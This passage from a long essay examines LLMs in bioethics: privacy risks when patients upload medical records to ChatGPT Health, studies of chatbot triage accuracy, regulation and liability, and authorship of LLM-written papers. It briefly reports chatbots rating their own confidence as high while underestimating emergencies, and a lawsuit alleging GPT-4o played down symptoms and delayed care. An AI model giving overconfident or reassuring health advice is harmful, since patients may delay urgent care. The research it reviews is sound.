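None of this shows that OpenAI has misused anyone's records. The company says it doesn't sell personal data, and users can turn off the training setting. But if a patient read the terms carefully in July and connected her records on that basis, her understanding of them would have been out of date by December.

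### From big data to the whole chart

In 2023 Cohen thought ChatGPT's privacy risks were much like those of big data, although BioEdge summarized him as saying that ChatGPT made the data easier for everyone to access. The familiar risk is what he calls data triangulation, in which someone identifies a person by matching several data sets, even if the sensitive one contains no names. That risk remains, but nobody needs to work out who the woman is, because she supplied the records through her own account and probably explained her worries as well.

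Cohen's fullest treatment of the problem is *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (Ajunwa, Parikh and Cohen, 2026), a short article in *JAMA*. It discusses patients who upload their whole records unfiltered, and describes possible benefits as well as the risks of privacy violations, discrimination and wider health disparities.

Cohen told Harvard Law Today that a patient who uploads all their records to a chatbot loses two advantages of a doctor's referral. A doctor who sends a patient with a new breast mass to a surgeon includes the imaging, the pathology and the relevant history, but leaves out a psychiatric record from ten years ago. Being selective protects the patient's privacy and shows the surgeon what to focus on.

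Cohen warns that people could face discrimination if their information gets out through a cyberattack or through prompts that lead a model to identify them. He considers federal protection against genetic discrimination weak, but he cites no case of a chatbot company's health data being used to discriminate.

The concern about disparities is that an LLM may carry bias from a patient's records into its advice. Suppose an emergency room nurse writes that a Black patient with sickle cell disease, which causes agonizing pain, is "drug-seeking". Cohen hopes an experienced clinician can recognize the bias behind the note, but an LLM may not. This is plausible, though it gives clinicians a little too much credit, since one of them wrote the note. By Cohen's own standard, the LLM should be compared with the next doctor who reads that chart.

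He also contrasted the chatbots with All of Us, a US government program that collects genetic and health data from hundreds of thousands of volunteers. The program has public terms, tiers of access based on how sensitive the data are, and a history of consulting communities. Private companies control the chatbots and get the benefits. OpenAI's November change sharpens this contrast, because patients' conversations can now help improve a commercial product without similar public oversight.

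### What patients could gain

Cohen listed the "democratization of knowledge" and the empowerment of patients among the positives in 2023. The case for them has grown since, partly because patients can see much more of their medical records. A physician quoted in Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* recalled that doctors didn't have to release their visit notes a decade ago but must now do so as soon as the notes are available. Doctors write those notes largely for other clinicians. A chatbot can translate them into plain language, compare a result with earlier ones and help the woman prepare questions for her appointment, at any hour and for little or no money. Cohen said he completely understood the attraction, given the cost of American care and the shortage of primary care doctors.

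He was also enthusiastic about LLMs in medicine generally, but leaned toward using them as tools for physicians rather than substitutes for them. A reasonable middle course for patients is to treat the answer as a starting point for learning more, as Peter Chang, a radiology researcher, advised in comments to Scientific American.

Cohen worried in 2023, according to BioEdge, that patients would grow more suspicious of their own doctors as AI became better at diagnosis. Some suspicion is healthy, since it may lead a patient to ask about an overlooked result. But it is hard to know when to trust a chatbot over a doctor, and a patient can't use the chatbot's stated confidence to decide. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots had to rate their own confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies whose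 urgency they had underestimated.

By 2025, Cohen's bigger worry was money. He borrowed W. Nicholson Price II's distinction between "pushing frontiers", which means making excellent American clinicians even better, and "democratizing expertise", which means using AI to spread fairly ordinary medical skill to people without good access to care. He thought democratizing expertise often had more ethical value but lacked a business model, and he wasn't optimistic that government would pay for it.

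ChatGPT's health feature is a partial counterexample, since anyone in the United States with a free account can use it. But at the July launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health. The feature is offered only in the United States and connects only to supported American hospital systems and a few other services. Someone who rarely sees a doctor also has few records to connect. The people who most need cheap expertise therefore get the general chatbot, which is still much more than many had before.

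### Testing the advice

All this assumes the advice is good. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested one important part of it: telling people how urgently they need care. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. They compared the resulting 960 recommendations with the judgments of three physicians. In half the cases, only one level of urgency was correct.

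| Correct advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%), the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This headline figure comes from just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. It did badly when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, its response mentioned an early sign of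 failing breathing but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

The test also required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran one standard variant of each of the 60 cases through six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough in 17% of responses to the original prompt and in 50% of free-text responses to patient-style messages. However, all of those free-text errors were advice to get care the same day, which the scorers had to file under "24–48 hours" because it wasn't "now". Many answers also told patients to go to the emergency department if another sign appeared.

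So the exact rate isn't very informative, since it varies so much with the format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. Their results don't excuse its handling of asthma, and "today" is also a poor answer for someone who is struggling to breathe.

Adding lab results and other findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because it sent fewer people with minor complaints to the doctor. The added findings didn't help in emergencies, where the error rate went from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be chance. In one case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt included only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results, which had no bearing on his danger. This is close to the problem Cohen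 described with uncurated records, although Ramaswamy and colleagues used short written cases, and Cohen knew of no study in which patients uploaded their full charts.

They found no significant effect of race, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. Stating a patient's race in a prompt also doesn't test what happens when a chart contains a stigmatizing note.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 7 of 150 responses, including 4 of the 50 high-risk ones. The earlier study used different cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

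Better models may not be enough, because patients have to describe their problem. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, describes a trial that gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use a chatbot or their usual source of information. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when given the full scenarios directly, but 34% when participants talked to them. Those participants did no better than people using a search engine, and they often left out information the chatbot needed. The best argument for connecting records is that they would fill some of these gaps, but a chatbot would still have to ask about recent changes, such as breathing that got worse an hour ago.

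### Who controls the models

Cohen warned in 2023 of an oligopoly in foundation models and unequal access to them. If only a few companies can afford to build such models, they set the price and terms for everyone else. A hospital or start-up that builds a product on one of these models depends on the model's owner.

Nagappan replied that size gave the big companies a place in the competition but didn't guarantee that they would win. She pointed to a leaked document from May 2023 which indicated that Google believed neither it nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting competitive advantage. The document also described open-source models as serious rivals. But she thought it underrated the companies' ecosystems, and she counted their data, expertise and computing power as advantages too.

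The open-weight models of 2026, whose parameters anyone can download, support what the leaked document said about the models themselves. The best are some months behind the leading companies' systems, which is close enough for many medical uses. A hospital with the necessary computers and staff can run one without sending its records anywhere. Outsiders can also examine the internal workings of these models, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe work on open-weight models that examined why multiple-choice answers go wrong. Internal features linked to medicine were active while a model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter.

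Very little of this helps the woman with the blood test. She wants something that connects to her hospital and her phone, and she probably already has a ChatGPT account. This supports Nagappan's point about ecosystems. Cohen's worry about who can build a model has partly become a worry about who already has the users and the connections to their records. Nagappan's hope that responsible deployment would become an advantage is harder to support. OpenAI weakened its training promise in November, and a patient who objects would have to notice the change before she could take her records elsewhere.

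### What regulators can reach

A few months before Cohen's ChatGPT article appeared, *The Challenges for Regulating Medical Use of ChatGPT* (Minssen, Vayena and Cohen, 2023) listed the problems that regulators around the world would have to address: privacy, medical device rules, competition, intellectual property, cybersecurity and liability. The woman's upload raises nearly all of these problems, and no single US regulator is responsible for all of them.

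Cohen told The Regulatory Review in 2025 that most health-related AI falls outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices and is the obvious agency to check a chatbot's medical advice. He said that people who expect medical AI to have had FDA review will almost always be disappointed. Some products go through review by showing that they resemble an earlier device, though that device may be quite unrelated. Others count as general wellness products. OpenAI says its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but Ramaswamy and colleagues quote the company's launch material as saying that the feature can recommend how urgently to seek follow-up care. They suggest that such tools may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

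Cohen was less sure that medical AI should be reviewed before release. Critics of such review compare medical AI to new surgical techniques, which the FDA doesn't approve either. Licensing, lawsuits and hospitals' own checks regulate those techniques instead. Cohen said his concern would depend on what other evidence of quality exists, who monitors the tool and how bad the worst outcome could be. By those criteria, a chatbot used at home should worry him more than most hospital tools, because it has no license, no hospital committee checks it, and the worst outcome is death.

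In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o played down his symptoms and persuaded him to delay care for about six weeks before he had a nearly fatal blood clot in his lungs. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), he asked the court to halt ChatGPT's health feature until an independent audit shows that it is safe. OpenAI denied the claims and said that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Patients will find it hard to prove that a chatbot's words caused an injury. Cohen has suggested an alternative modeled on compensation for vaccine injuries, in which AI makers would pay into a fund and injured patients could claim from it without proving fault.

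## A scholarly paper written with a model: authorship and bioethics scholarship

Journals expect a named person to answer for a scholarly paper, even when an LLM drafts it. Cohen didn't list authorship among the issues in either abstract of his 2023 article. The clearest position he has put his name to is in *Guidelines for ethical use and acknowledgement of large language models in academic writing*, which he and six others published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024.

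Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Timo Minssen led the work, according to their research center for bioscience law at the University of Copenhagen (CeBIL, 2024). Cohen signed the guidelines as one of several collaborators and might have written them differently alone.

### The 2024 guidelines

The group set three criteria for using an LLM in academic writing: a human vets the text and guarantees its accuracy, the human authors contribute substantially, and they acknowledge the LLM.

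On vetting, Porsdam Mann compares the LLM to a junior author whose senior colleague has to answer for everything the junior contributes. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported that at least one researcher must guarantee the paper's accuracy and answer for each substantive claim.

The human contribution can be text, ideas, data or something else. People who run experiments or analyze data will nearly always contribute enough. Porsdam Mann saw more risk in fields such as philosophy, where someone could have an LLM write a whole article and contribute almost nothing themselves. Much of bioethics carries the same risk.

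The guidelines require authors to acknowledge any use of an LLM. Authors need to say which one they used and how only if readers need this to reproduce, evaluate or understand the work. The group also wrote a template statement for authors submitting manuscripts, the "LLM Use Acknowledgement", according to Times Higher Education's *Scholars share guidelines for ‘ethical’ use of AI in research* (2024).

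The group deliberately asked for no more than this, on the principle that LLMs should "neither lower nor raise the standard of responsibility" in research. Porsdam Mann gave a practical reason in Sjøgren's *Using artificial intelligence to write scientific articles can be ethical* (2025). If journals made researchers document every prompt and edit, the records would quickly become unmanageable, and researchers would use LLMs without telling anyone. Estimates he had at the time suggested that 5% to 20% of scientific articles already contained some LLM text, and it was hard to prove which ones.

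He is probably right about the prompts, but authors can disclose much without publishing any. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argued that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosures. His own disclosure is two sentences long. He lists what he used GPT-5.6 Sol for, including searching for legal precedents, finding words from their definitions and helping with the bibliography, and adds that he wrote all the text himself. An author can write a list like this in a few minutes, and a referee can use it to decide where to look for mistakes.

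### A bioethicist with an argument and a drafted paper

Suppose a bioethicist thinks hospitals should repay living kidney donors for lost wages. She gives an LLM her thesis, her two main arguments, the objection she most wants to answer and a dozen papers. It drafts 6,000 words, and she asks for changes until she is satisfied.

She has contributed substantially, since the thesis and the structure are hers. Vetting the draft is more work, because she has to open every source to check that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT made up 47% of its references in medical papers, cited 46% inaccurately, and got only 7% right. Newer models that search the web do much better, but she still has to check. She also has to decide whether she believes each step of the argument,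 because a fluent draft can commit her to something she never meant, such as paying donors for the risk as well as the wages.

Suppose the draft contains a good reply to the objection, one she hadn't thought of. Porsdam Mann holds that an idea's origin is irrelevant as long as the idea advances science, and that an idea resting on argument needs only the usual acknowledgement. The origin does seem irrelevant to whether the reply is good. But she also ought to credit anyone who made the same point earlier, and she may not know that anyone did.

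Mathematicians have already run into this problem. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A moral argument is probably harder to trace than a theorem, because two people can make the same argument in quite different words.

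A scholar who typed only "write a paper about kidney donors' wages" would contribute too little to be an author, however carefully she checked the result. It is less clear whether she would be an author if she asked for ten arguments and developed the best one. Porsdam Mann allows that writing good prompts could be a substantial contribution of a new kind. Choosing well among ten arguments takes expertise, but so does refereeing a paper, which doesn't make the referee an author.

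### Why the model can't be the author

The guidelines build on the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many medical journals follow. An author must contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work or to its data, draft the paper or revise it critically, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. Someone who does only some of these things gets an acknowledgement instead.

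Soon after ChatGPT's release, a few papers listed it as an author. Alser and Waisberg (2023), in *Concerns with the Usage of ChatGPT in Academia and Medicine*, checked four of them against the ICMJE authorship rules. In three, ChatGPT had written parts of the text, which met one condition. In the fourth, human authors had analyzed its answers, so it was closer to a research participant. ChatGPT had not approved the final version or accepted responsibility in any of the four.

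Many journals have since banned the practice. Springer's *Guidance on Use of LLMs (Large Language Models)* gives the usual reason, that authorship carries accountability and nobody can effectively hold an LLM accountable. Having a program print a sentence accepting responsibility changes very little, because a journal that suspects fraud can ask a human author for her records or write to her employer, but can do neither with an LLM.

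### Whether someone can be an author without writing

The accountability rule excludes the LLM from authorship, but it doesn't settle whether a bioethicist who wrote none of the sentences is an author. Hurshman and colleagues argue that she can be. Three of the four also worked on the 2024 guidelines, but Cohen was not involved.

They describe two professors, Smith and Jones. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticizes it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the result and adds her name as senior author. Jones does the same with an LLM, also called Charlie, and discloses its use. Smith meets all four ICMJE conditions for authorship without writing any of the text, since critical revision counts in place of drafting. Jones did the same things, so if Smith is an author, Jones is too.

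The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. A critic could deny that Smith is an author. Hurshman and colleagues accept that authorship rules are vague and open to revision, but point out that requiring each author to write some of the text would deny credit to thousands of people who collected and interpreted data. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modeling, for example, had more than 15,000 coauthors, most of whom can't have written any of it.

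This reply works better for medicine than for bioethics. Hurshman and colleagues cite a count in which empirical bioethics papers averaged 2.97 authors and conceptual papers averaged 1.35. Conceptual papers rarely have a team that needs credit for collecting data, and their authors often discover that an argument fails by writing it out. Hurshman and colleagues accept that literature and law may need stricter ideas of authorship, and conceptual bioethics arguably belongs with those fields.

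One could also distinguish Smith from Jones because only Smith trained a junior colleague. Hurshman and colleagues answer that this difference may be a good reason to discourage LLM drafts but has no bearing on who wrote the paper. They add that LLMs could help researchers who can't afford to hire a postdoc.

They also concede a more important difference. Smith can hope that a human Charlie won't make stupid mistakes, but Jones can't rely on this and has to read much more critically. She may also have to answer for every part of the paper, because there is nobody else to do so. They conclude that a responsible Jones may in some sense be more of an author than Smith. The guidelines' aim of neither raising nor lowering the standard is therefore a little misleading in practice, because a person working alone with an LLM has to do more to meet the same standard.

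Some mathematicians reject the approach entirely. Giovanni Mongardi, in a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, argued that prompting an LLM with a known question, then understanding and writing up the answer, is indistinguishable from buying a finished paper and learning what it says. The objection is strong against someone who supplies only the question, since anyone can find a famous open problem, but weaker against Jones, who supplied the thesis and told readers how she worked. However, a journal has only her word for both, and someone who bought a paper could say the same.

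### The paper signed by Claude

On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper with the byline "Claude, Anthropic". Claude is the company's LLM. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators, or rules that move the points of a space around. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear operator keeps the points of some line on that line. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar must hold in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces. Claude constructed an operator for which this fails.

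According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a note at the end of the paper attributes the proof to an internal research model, which found it on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the proof, and worked with Claude to improve the wording. The paper also credits a construction from an October result by OpenAI, which Claude had read on 5 November.

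Anthropic clearly meets the acknowledgement criterion, since the byline tells readers that a model produced the paper. The vetting was also unusually thorough. The researchers read the proof, and Anthropic released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. An outside group rebuilt that version, ran it through three separate checkers, and confirmed that the Lean statement matches the original problem, as Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes.

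The guarantee is less clear. The byline includes a company, which can correct or withdraw the paper, but no person who answers for it. The human contribution also looks too small. Reading, confirming and rewording a proof wouldn't normally make someone its author, and the closing note credits the model with finding it. The senior-author analogy doesn't help the researchers either, because Smith gave Charlie a thesis and a structure.

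They would therefore have misled readers by signing as the authors, and the byline they chose was more honest. But under the ICMJE rules, a correct and important paper then has no eligible author, because the people contributed too little and Claude can't be accountable. Journals could solve most of this problem by letting a named person guarantee a paper without claiming to have written it. Hurshman and colleagues are also open to crediting the LLM, but their reason is that listing Jones alone makes her appear to have done more than Smith, who shares the credit with a postdoc.

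Human vetting may not always be possible. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which became public in November 2026, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers have accepted it, but no human has read it, according to Novaknown. People can still check that the formal statement is the right one, and they need to. In about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October, the formal statement did not match the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

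Bioethicists have no equivalent of Lean for moral arguments. If the kidney paper contains a bad inference, somebody has to notice it by reading.

### Bioethicists test the models on their own work

The other two lead articles in the October 2023 issue were about what bioethicists themselves do. Cohen wrote neither of them.

In *AUTOGEN*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues further trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on their own publications. They made one version from each of three scholars' work and a fourth from all three combined, then had the models write sections of existing and hypothetical papers. The outputs varied more in quality than those of the original GPT-3, but many were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas. The researchers concluded that such models could help considerably with prose and somewhat less with ideas.

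The commentaries raised worries about bias, conformity, lower standards and harm to academic publishing. In their 2024 reply, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defended "co-creation", in which people help to create, select and edit the material and remain responsible for it. The worry about conformity seems especially relevant to a model trained on one scholar's work, because it may help her repeat herself.

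Tuning a model this way may also affect how much credit the bioethicist gets. NUS Medicine, the medical school of the National University of Singapore, describes surveys in which people gave LLM users much less credit than those who did the same work without one, but gave users of personalized LLMs as much credit as people who wrote unaided. This is a little odd, because her old papers may make the draft sound like her, but they don't show that she thought of the new argument or checked it.

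In the remaining lead article, Vasiliki Rahimzadeh and colleagues asked whether future clinicians still need traditional ethics teaching. They teach first-year students at Baylor College of Medicine to analyze cases using a five-step "Ethics Work Up". In March 2023 they asked GPT-4 for an ethics work-up on a woman refusing a cesarean section she needed, without giving it any details or explaining the method. It invented a case very similar to the one they use in class and analyzed it under the headings of autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The exchange, including follow-up questions on Texas law and feminist philosophy, took under five minutes.

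They concluded that ChatGPT was worth considering as a teaching tool but was an imperfect substitute for human teachers. Their transcript supports this caution. The woman in the case insists on a vaginal delivery, yet ChatGPT wrote that if she needs a cesarean, it would be unethical to go ahead with a vaginal delivery "against the woman's wishes". This fluent sentence reverses her wishes. Current models are much less likely to make this mistake, but a student who trusted the 2023 answer could have missed the central fact of the case.

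The references in *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems* include two more critical replies from the issue. Meier's reply, on ChatGPT's responses to dilemmas in medical ethics, had the subtitle "The devil is in the details", which fits the cesarean transcript well. Laacke and Gauckler objected in their title that personalized models "fail to do what ethics is all about". That kind of objection can apply even when a model's answer is correct. An obstetrician has to explain her decision to her patient and respond to what the patient says, and a correct analysis prepares her poorly for that if she couldn't have worked it out herself.

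Rahimzadeh advised ethics teachers to give students clear rules about using ChatGPT. The rules probably matter more than the choice of model. Hurshman and colleagues concede that people who rely heavily on LLM drafts may lose some of their ability to judge them, but they also cite an early meta-analysis of college-level studies in which structured uses, such as tutoring, were associated with large gains in learning and moderate gains in critical thinking. A teacher could have students write their own work-up of the cesarean case, then look for the sentence in GPT-4's version that misrepresents the patient.
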